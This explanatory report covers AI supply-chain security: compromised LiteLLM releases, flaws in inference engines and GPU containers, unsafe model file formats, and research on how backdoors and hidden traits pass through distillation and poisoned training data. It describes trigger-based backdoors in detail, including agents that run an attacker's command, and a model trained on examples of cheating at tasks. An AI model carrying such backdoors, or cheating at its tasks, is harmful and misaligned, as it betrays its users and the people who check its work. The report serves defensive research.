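Few victims have come forward. Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train AI models, said in March that it had suffered a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise, according to a TechCrunch report cited in CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026). By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October release. But Wiz saw an attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours to find out which AI models they could reach. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the victim's expense. In a few cases the attacker also listed the account's users and access keys.

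Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a breach, so the lack of named victims is weak evidence that little happened. Still, the figures support only the conclusion that the March release exposed secrets from about 2,500 identifiable organisations. It is not known what share of them lost anything more.

### Who escaped, and why

The simplest protection was to pin the version, which means telling the installer to fetch one exact release. A project pinned to LiteLLM 1.82.6 in March, or to 1.106.2 in October, would not have fetched the malicious code from PyPI. Anyone who asked for LiteLLM without naming a version could get the newest release. So could anyone who used another package that did so, and they may not have known they had LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious March versions to be installed.

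The March attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's own cloud service or users of its official Docker image, whose dependencies were pinned. In October, using the official image didn't protect users, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built it. The attacker also replaced the images behind labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", so customers who had asked for the stable version got the malware. Pinning works only if the name always refers to the same file, and labels like these can be reassigned to a different one.

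Enterprise customers who got LiteLLM from the company's private registry escaped the October attack because the attacker published only to public registries. A private registry isolates its users from a bad public release, much as an availability zone isolates machines from a fire in a neighboring zone. It would not protect them if it automatically copied every new public release or if an attacker gained access to it.

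Having fewer dependencies also helps. In May 2026 a different attack put malicious code into more than 170 packages on npm, the registry for JavaScript, and two on PyPI, including the official library of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models but was unaffected because it sends requests to them directly instead of installing that library.

However, pinning also blocks repairs. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. It later disclosed a serious flaw in the gateway, affecting versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Users who pinned 1.82.6 and stayed on it avoided the compromised release but still had this flaw.

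### Flaws that need no malicious release

That flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was an ordinary programming mistake in how the gateway checked a user's key. An attacker without an account could exploit it by sending a crafted request to a vulnerable gateway. Attackers did so within 36 hours of disclosure, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug*. They needed to reach each gateway over the network, but they did not have to poison a package and wait for someone to install it.

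Exploiting two other LiteLLM flaws required an account. The security company Check Point found that one let any user, even one with read-only access, take over the gateway, and that attackers could use the other to redirect requests and capture API keys for AI providers. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports fixes for both and mentions no attacks. Many organisations get LiteLLM as part of another product, so they may depend on that product's maker to install the fixes.

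Developers can also spread a flaw by copying code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo Security described a group of such flaws, which it called ShadowMQ, in inference engines, the programs that run trained models. These engines often divide work among several processes, which send Python objects to one another. Some used a format called pickle, which can run code when a program opens it, and did not properly check who had sent the message. (The same format makes some model files dangerous to load.)

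Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta fixed it in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly the same pattern in vLLM, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang and other engines. According to a comment in the vulnerable SGLang file, the code was adapted from vLLM. Because the projects had copied the code instead of sharing a package, each needed its own fix. Nvidia issued one for TensorRT-LLM, but Oligo considered SGLang's fixes incomplete at the time.

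The vendors' advisories also show that the same mistake was more dangerous in some products than in others. vLLM's maintainers said the flaw affected only an older engine, and only when it ran across several machines. An attacker would normally need to control the main machine or interfere with the network between the machines first, and could then use the flaw to take over the rest. Oligo found thousands of connections of this general type openly reachable on the internet, but it did not report attacks that used ShadowMQ.

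Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one GPU server, each in a container meant to isolate it from the others. Many of these companies rely on the same software, Nvidia's Container Toolkit, to give the containers access to the GPUs. In September 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that could let a malicious container take control of the whole server. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, and the company issued another in February 2025.

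Wiz disclosed a second route out of the container, CVE-2025-23266, that July. An attacker could exploit it with a three-line container file, and Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Nvidia fixed it in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Wiz demonstrated the flaws but did not report criminals using them. An attacker would have had to get a container onto each server, so they could not have reached all the vulnerable environments at once. The greater danger was to customers who shared a server with a stranger, since the stranger could have reached their models and data.

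### What the new safeguards would have stopped

Several organisations changed their rules after the March attack, and the October attack tested some of the changes.

| Safeguard | Against the March attack | Against the October attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed references to build tools | Could have kept the malicious Trivy out | No effect |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Would have left no lasting PyPI token to steal | In place, but the attacker used the real pipeline |
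| Signatures and build records | Could have exposed the release to users who checked | Valid signature, but the build record named the wrong source |
| GitHub's three-day wait | Would have delayed many routine updates until the release was gone | The same |
| PyPI's 14-day rule | No effect | In place, but no effect |

Short-lived credentials address the kind of theft that made the March attack possible. Under trusted publishing, PyPI recognises a project's build pipeline and gives it a credential that expires after 15 minutes, so the project no longer has to store a permanent token. Akamai reports that Telnyx adopted the system after its own compromise. It works best if the publishing job runs separately from tools such as scanners, because malware inside that job could use the credential before it expired. Trusted publishing gave no protection in October because the attacker could make LiteLLM's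 pipeline publish.

LiteLLM also began publishing build records after March so users could check where a release came from. Since November, it has signed its releases without a stored signing key, so there is one less secret to steal. That would not have stopped the October attack either, because the pipeline would still have signed whatever the attacker gave it. The old rule about the office laptop might have stopped it, although someone with the owner's token may have been able to switch the rule off.

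GitHub changed Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates, so that by default it waits three days before proposing a new version that isn't a security fix. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026) quotes GitHub's reasoning that this outlasts most such attacks without delaying updates too long. Both LiteLLM attacks were over in less than three hours. But the wait doesn't protect someone who installs the newest version by hand, and it depends on somebody else finding the malware in the meantime, as McMahon did in March after installing it.

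In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, which closed a gap in pinning. One release can contain several files, for different operating systems and Python versions, and developers could previously add files years after publication. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version. A user who had pinned the version number, but not the fingerprint of the exact file, might have installed it.

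The rule would not have stopped either LiteLLM attack, because both used new version numbers. PyPI knows of no attack that had used the gap, so this was a rare case of fixing a weakness before anyone exploited it. The rule does cause a small inconvenience for some projects. In the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a developer counted 1,295 projects that, over about a year, had added files to a release at least 14 days after it came out. Those projects would now have to publish a new version instead. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had added support for Python 3.14 that late.

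Exposed keys still need to be revoked, even when these rules are followed. Aqua knew about its breach more than two weeks before the attack on Trivy, and LiteLLM had known about its exposed file since May. Both had started to deal with the problem, but in each case at least one credential still worked at the time of the attack.

LiteLLM also plans to distribute fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before it publishes them. It argues that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. Organisations that get the private fix will have time to update, but everyone else will keep running the flawed version in the meantime, without knowing about the flaw.

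## How far does a flawed model spread through copying and distillation?

Unlike a flawed software package, which users can replace with a fixed version, a flawed model can pass its flaw to models that developers fine-tune from it or train on its answers, and correcting the original does not fix them. The flaw may be harmful code in the model's file that runs on a user's computer when they load the file, or a harmful behaviour that the model has learned. Scanners can often find the code, but they can't predict how a model will behave.

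### Files that run code

A file that holds only a model's weights runs no code by itself. But developers like to load a working model with one command, so many files also describe the model's structure. Pickle, the Python format involved in the ShadowMQ flaws, stores this description as instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions can call functions, so an attacker can add a call that installs malware or copies passwords. The malicious code runs as soon as someone loads the file, before they use the model.

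Safer formats limit what a file can contain. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, holds the weights and little else. PyTorch's weights-only setting still reads pickle files but accepts only numbers and a few other simple types. In both cases the user has to get the model's code separately, and gains little safety if that code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights. ONNX describes the whole model, but only with a fixed list of mathematical operations.

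Model formats that avoid pickle can still be unsafe. TensorFlow's SavedModel, for example, can run arbitrary code by design. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in loading tools that their makers promote as secure. Each flaw let a model file run any code the attacker chose. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a library that describes models in JSON, a plain text format. JSON can't run by itself, but the software that reads it has to find and build whatever the file names, and a mistake in that step can let an attacker run code.

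### Following 16,977 flagged models

Three researchers at Adelaide University traced what happens to unsafe models after they are flagged. Their October 2026 study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, starts from 16,977 models on Hugging Face, less than 1% of the hub, that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The researchers searched GitHub for the models' exact names, and searched Hugging Face for models fine-tuned from them and for Spaces, which are public applications that run on the hub.

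| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

None of these figures counts attacks. The flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and the company is unlikely to have planted an attack in it. A reference may also be a line in a list that no program ever reads. When the researchers kept only non-test Python code, 817 repositories remained, about a sixth of the total. The packages are weaker evidence still, since a package counts if its repository mentions a flagged model, even if the package itself does not contain the model.

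The researchers found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could matter, and 553 of them had no protection against the weakness. In 261 of these, a safeguard was available but the developer had left it out or switched it off. Some of the 261 may be safe in practice, because PyTorch has applied its weights-only restriction by default since early 2025. The researchers read the code but did not run it, so they can't say how many of the 553 an attacker could exploit. They found no code that checked where a model came from or whether someone had altered it.

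The study could also understate the problem. It could not cover private code or models from other hubs, and scanners do not catch everything. Other researchers have got malicious pickle files past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. Digregorio and colleagues report that Kaggle, another large hub, does not publicly document any scanning of the models its users upload.

The spread through fine-tuning was uneven. Four flagged models account for about half of the 419 derivatives. Derivatives of one of these four, which classifies text as positive or negative, account for 52% of all the derivatives' downloads. Harmful code doesn't pass automatically to a fine-tuned model, because the training program normally writes a new file. Only 43 of the derivatives are flagged themselves, although many may never have been scanned. However, 20 of the text classifier's 24 derivatives still use the older file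 format, which can contain code.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Converting a model to a safe format removes the code but keeps the weights, and so everything the model has learned. A fine-tuned copy starts from those weights, so it may keep a flaw unless the new training removes it. In distillation, the student has its own weights and learns only from the teacher's output, but deleting every bad answer from that output may not be enough to produce a clean student.

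Subliminal learning is an exception. A student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that never mentions the trait. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
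3. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. They fine-tune a student on the rest, typically 10,000 examples, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the student model named it 50.4% of the time.

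Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer largely requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a plausible reason. The teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which digits it generates. This effect depends on the teacher's exact weights, not on what the numbers mean. A student with nearly the same weights can learn to reproduce those digits through the same internal change, which makes it prefer cats too. A student with different weights has to learn them through a different change, which need not create that preference.

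*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports the idea of a shared internal change. The researchers identified one direction in the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes while working) that corresponded to the trait. Students acquired almost none of the trait when the researchers removed that direction while the teacher wrote its lists, but they did acquire it when the researchers added the direction and left out the instruction.

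*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives the clearest comparison of different starting models. It tested two students trained on the same million number lists, all written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single run, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap. A different starting model therefore greatly weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

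### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them, so fine-tuning takes much less computing power. The effect was strongest for add-ons of medium size and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing text that tells a model what it is. The student that named the wolf 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the system prompt used in its training.

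This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to attack someone, but LoRA is popular, and many developers never change a model's default prompt. A failed transfer also doesn't mean that the data are clean. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 students barely changed, yet the researchers could approximately recover the teacher's hidden instruction from the same data. The data therefore contained information that the students' training had failed to transfer, and a different training method might succeed.

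Ordinary sentences can also carry traits from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from paraphrases written by a biased teacher model. The students' preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points when they openly contradicted it. The researchers had filtered the paraphrases for content, so a developer can't rule out a transfer by reading the training data and finding nothing wrong.

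*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews earlier work in which sentences also seem to carry traits between model families better than numbers do. This could be because the words contain hints of the trait that filters miss and any model can learn. If so, better filters would reduce the transfer, though they would not help against a signal unrelated to meaning.

There is less evidence on harmful traits than on harmless ones such as a fondness for dolphins. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. About 250 number lists from a sycophantic teacher were enough to make the student agree with false statements around 94% of the time. But the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and the researchers scored its answers with a program that measures how similar two texts are.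 The result is therefore weak evidence of how many examples a modern model would need.

### When the teacher grades the student's own words

In on-policy distillation the student, not the teacher, writes the answers. The teacher supplies, at each position, the probability it would have given to every possible next token. Training then reduces the gap between the two models' probabilities. If the student gives a token the probability s and the teacher gives it t, the gap at that position is

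sum over all tokens of s × log(s / t)

which is zero when they agree. Developers like the method because the student gets corrections on the mistakes it actually makes. It also seems safer, since the student never sees an answer that the teacher wrote.

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could still pass from teacher to student. They trained teachers to help with harmful requests if the prompt contained a certain uncommon word, and otherwise to refuse. Each teacher then trained a clean student on about 10,000 prompts, a few of which contained the trigger word. They tried four pairs of Llama and Qwen models, the largest with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student.

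When about 50 prompts (0.5%) contained the trigger, the attack success rate in the students was between 31.7% and 71.7%. At 2%, it reached 89.2% in the pair that did worst. Three conventional kinds of distillation produced success rates of only 53–62% in that pair, so on-policy distillation passed on the backdoor more effectively. However, the student's compliance did not depend entirely on the trigger, since it also complied with about 16% of harmful requests without one, a rate that varied a lot between runs.

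The backdoor spread much as before even when the researchers filtered out every harmful answer the students wrote during training. Filtering failed because the teacher's probabilities carry the signal even when the answer is harmless. Suppose the student starts to refuse a request that contains the trigger. A filter for harmful answers would keep the refusal, but the backdoored teacher gives its words a low probability, so the update makes the student less likely to refuse next time. When the researchers removed the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger, the backdoor almost disappeared.

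### A sudden threshold

In *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, the same group (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that read images. They trained teachers to refuse to answer when a picture contained a faint patch of texture. Across six teacher-student pairs from three model families, the backdoor appeared suddenly in the student once the share of its training pictures with the patch passed a threshold. In one LLaVA pair, the student never refused at shares up to 10%, but refused 99.4% of the time at 12.5%. Other pairs crossed the threshold at lower shares, including one at about 5%.

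A formula in the paper accounts for the jump. If p is the student's current probability of refusing and z is the same thing in log-odds, each update changes z in proportion to

p(1 − p)(h − z)

where h is the level towards which the teacher pulls. At a refusal probability of 0.1%, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001. At 50% it is 0.25, or 250 times larger. The student therefore hardly changes for a long time, then changes very fast. Its own refusals speed this up, because they give the teacher more text to reinforce. The formula may also explain why far fewer triggers were enough in the text experiments. A small chatbot already goes along with some harmful requests, whereas it almost never refuses to describe an ordinary photograph.

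Near the threshold, the outcome varies by chance from run to run. In one Qwen pair, at a share of 7.5%, the success rate averaged 66.5% over three runs, and the reported spread implies that two ended near 100% and the third at zero. A developer who tested a student early in training, or after a run that happened to end at zero, could easily conclude that the teacher was safe.

Filtering out refusals again made little difference, and success rates stayed between 78% and 99.7% in all six pairs. Fu and colleagues then created a backdoor without tampering with the student's training data. They trained a teacher to answer normally even when a faint texture covered the whole picture, but to give more probability to refusal words. Students that learned from this teacher on clean pictures still developed a backdoor, though a weaker one. The researchers don't yet know exactly why. If the result holds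 up, an attacker would only need to publish an attractive teacher model, and inspecting its answers would not reveal the attack.

### What limits inheritance

Using a different starting model gives good protection against traits hidden in numbers, but the backdoor experiments are less reassuring. In six of the ten text and image pairs, the backdoor spread even though the teacher and student were different sizes and so could not have had the same weights. However, in all ten pairs, both models came from the same family, and members of a family tend to share a vocabulary and much of their training data. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of transfer between families. One barrier to it is that comparing probabilities token by token is awkward when two models divide text into different tokens.

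Mixing teachers should dilute a bad one, but there is little or no direct evidence on how much. If a backdoored teacher gives a harmful word a probability of 90% and three clean teachers each give it 1%, the average is about 23%. That may not be low enough, because the teacher in the clean-picture experiment had a target of at most 20% for its refusal words. Mixing also fails if the teachers were all distilled from one earlier model. The K2-Horizon team used several teachers, and outsiders would struggle to establish how independent they were.

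Traits do not generally grow stronger as they pass from model to model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven traits over repeated rounds of distillation, in which each trait usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer might notice. Transfer also varies unpredictably between traits. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), student models that learned from text summaries almost always picked up a love of whales but never a love of giraffes.

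Cleaning up afterwards works only partly. Further training on clean data cut the success rate of Fu and colleagues' text backdoor from 89% to 55%, and clean data can strengthen some kinds of poison. Their defence works during distillation, by replacing uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and checking whether the teacher's probabilities change suspiciously. This reduced the success rate to 15%, but the stricter settings made the student worse at ordinary tasks, and the method assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word.

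It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation applies to it. Companies also distil small models from their own large ones, and the two are likely to be closely related, as in the experiments where backdoors spread. But these companies can inspect and retrain both models, while a developer who distils from someone else's model often can't. In all of these distillation experiments, the researchers planted the trait or backdoor themselves, so the results show that a flaw can pass from teacher to student, but not how often this has happened in products that people use.

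## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

In the distillation experiments, the researchers corrupted a model directly. An outsider can rarely do that to a company's model, but might get harmful text into its training data. One might expect the rest of the data to dilute that text, so that a few hundred bad pages among billions of good ones would have no effect.

Earlier research mostly assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in 2024 by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining data. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets about 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to supply 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attacks needed a fixed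 percentage, a model ten times larger would take ten times as many documents, so large models would be much harder to poison than small ones.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data it takes to change a model by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained a model on each combination three times.

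Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken.

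With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the data was

420,000 / (20 × number of parameters)

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
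| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The larger models were still vulnerable, even though the poisoned share of their training data was more than 20 times smaller. In the 15.1 trillion tokens of the largest K2-Horizon model, 250 such poisoned documents would be one token in 36 million, but nobody has tested the attack at that scale.

Adding clean text probably fails to dilute the poison because the trigger never occurs in that text. A billion more ordinary sentences change what a model predicts after ordinary words, but should do little to change what it predicts after the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution.

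A second set of experiments used Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more poisoned examples in total when many of them were packed into one training step, perhaps because a model needs several separate updates to learn the backdoor.

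### Clean data during and after the attack

Fine-tuning gave much the same result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Raising the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. According to the curves they fitted, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about three to five more poisoned examples, though other formulas might fit equally well.

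The number of poisoned samples needed depends on how the developer trains the model, so 250 is not a general threshold. In one GPT-3.5 test, the number rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate (the size of each update) by a factor of 16.

Clean data counteracted the poison more effectively when it came afterward. Further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened Pythia's language-switching backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had arranged the poisoned data. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate to almost zero.

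Examples that contradict the backdoor weaken it much faster. In GPT-3.5, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers significantly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and similar training nearly removed it from Pythia. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. Ordinary safety training corrects some behaviours, such as helping with harmful requests, but it may not cover the behaviour an attacker chooses. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

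### From pretraining to a working agent

Earlier evidence was mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. Zhang and colleagues found that a backdoor planted during pretraining to make models produce gibberish survived, while one that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had inserted theirs by fine-tuning.

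Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor from pretraining through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison (about 500,000 short documents). They then post-trained the models on only clean data, in three stages: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice tasks that software could check. This produced agents that write commands for a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make them write the attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared.

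The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary-looking text that would occur naturally on a particular company's machines, so the attacker would not have to do anything after the model's release.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, one try | Rare trigger, 32 tries | Rare trigger, one try |
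|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The columns for 32 tries count a request as a success if the agent wrote the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. This is a reasonable measure if an agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success, but it gives numbers much larger than the risk in any single use. All the figures are averages of three training runs, which varied a lot. For the middle size, the 32-try rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

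The tries were not independent either. At 10.9% per try, 32 independent tries would succeed at least once about 97.5% of the time, not 51.9%. Part of the gap comes from averaging such different runs, and part presumably arises because some requests set off the backdoor repeatedly while others never did.

Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, the finished agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Post-training made the backdoor work more often when the trigger was present. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's 32-try rate rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after training on worked examples, which taught it the format for issuing commands. The two later stages barely changed that rate.

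These figures come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. Sample conversations that demonstrated the link reached only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger at the largest size. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites the way a model responds but doesn't correct a false claim it has learned. If so, searching the training data for suspicious conversations targets the less effective kind of poison.

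Smaller doses were much less effective. With 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size. With 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests in one run of the largest model, again over 32 tries. With 50,000, it worked on 0.8% in another run of that model but on 20.8% in a run of the middle-sized one. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they don't reliably show how many documents an attack needs.

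Documents also differ in length. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contained slightly more text than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. Anthropic, which took part in both studies, notes in its account of the earlier one that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page in the training data could make that page longer.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

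Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poison did almost nothing until they added clean data. Their main experiment used subliminal learning. They told a Qwen model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the same Qwen model had written for other users, without the instruction. The student now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

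Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the German rate to at most 4%. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the German rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of them poisoned. It was zero when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, a formula that divides an effect among its possible causes. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, so the student can link German to either. It mostly links German to the task, which needs a smaller change to its weights. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Clean lists without German rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name. The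 share of the trait that appears when someone mentions Michael is then

1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, and c is much larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500:

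- 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%.
- Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples (q = 1) gives 76%.
- Adding 100,000 unrelated examples (q = 0) leaves the figure at 3%.

In the experiment, the corresponding rates were 0%, 72% and 0%, the last when general instructions replaced the clean lists. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the close match is not independent evidence for the formula.

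The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. In another experiment, the answers for Michael were outdated bird names, while other users got modern ones. With enough modern names in the training data, a Qwen student answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century 71.9% of the time, up from 8.1%. In a test with images, a small classifier was trained on 500 mislabelled digits, each with a white patch, and misread 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

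A more worrying test used examples of a model cheating on its tasks, under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples were mixed with a larger number of honest ones under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7%. So a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe.

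All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning two small models, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. The effect disappeared from the German experiment when the researchers used a simpler training algorithm. The formula also does not explain why a Gemma model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

### Why the results are compatible

Each of these experiments varied something different.

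| Experiment | What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Clean data and model size | Number of poisoned documents | Little change |
| Souly and colleagues, later training | Clean data after the poison | The poison already learned | Weaker |
| Hu and colleagues, main test | Model size | Poison and total data | Stronger in larger models |
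| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | Matching clean data mixed in | Number of poisoned examples | Much stronger, from almost nothing |

The first and last rows look hardest to reconcile, but the models were trained on different mixes of data. In the Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues, every dataset already included a harmful request without the trigger for each poisoned one, with a refusal as the answer. This gave the model a contrast that the student models in *Homeopathic Learning* lacked when they trained on poison alone. Pretraining data probably provides the same contrast, because it contains plenty of ordinary text without the trigger.

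The regression formula leads to a similar conclusion. As the amount of matching clean data increases, the formula's last term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches 1 / (1 + c/P), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the amount of clean data. The first clean examples therefore affect the result much more than later ones, which have almost no effect. It is unknown whether the formula applies to pretraining.

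The percentage of poisoned data can still matter. Rando and Tramèr found in 2023 that poisoning less than about 5% of preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer) failed to create a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers in general. Clarke and colleagues saw the German effect weaken again when the poison was so sparse that a typical training step contained less than one poisoned example.

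A larger model doesn't always help the attacker either. Larger models kept more of the agent backdoor, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that they kept proportionally less of a poison that shifted beliefs.

### How much applies to commercial models?

The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 30 times as many parameters as the largest that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, and over 90 times as many as the largest in the agent study. Neither study found any sign that larger models resist these backdoors, but both trends could change outside the range of sizes tested. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Their results come from only three model sizes and vary widely between runs, so this prediction needs testing in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

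The planted behaviours were also simple. One was writing gibberish, which is a nuisance, and the agent backdoor only had to reproduce one memorised command. Anthropic acknowledges that more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code, may be harder to plant. The agent study is consistent with this, since 250 documents failed to plant its backdoor. But a simple behaviour can be enough for a serious attack. The command in the agent study fetched a program that the attacker could change at any time.

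Perhaps the most important uncertainty is what large labs filter out. Both pretraining studies put the poison straight into the training data, so they did not test whether outsiders could get it past a lab's filters. Labs may also later train their models on carefully chosen text, a step neither study reproduced.

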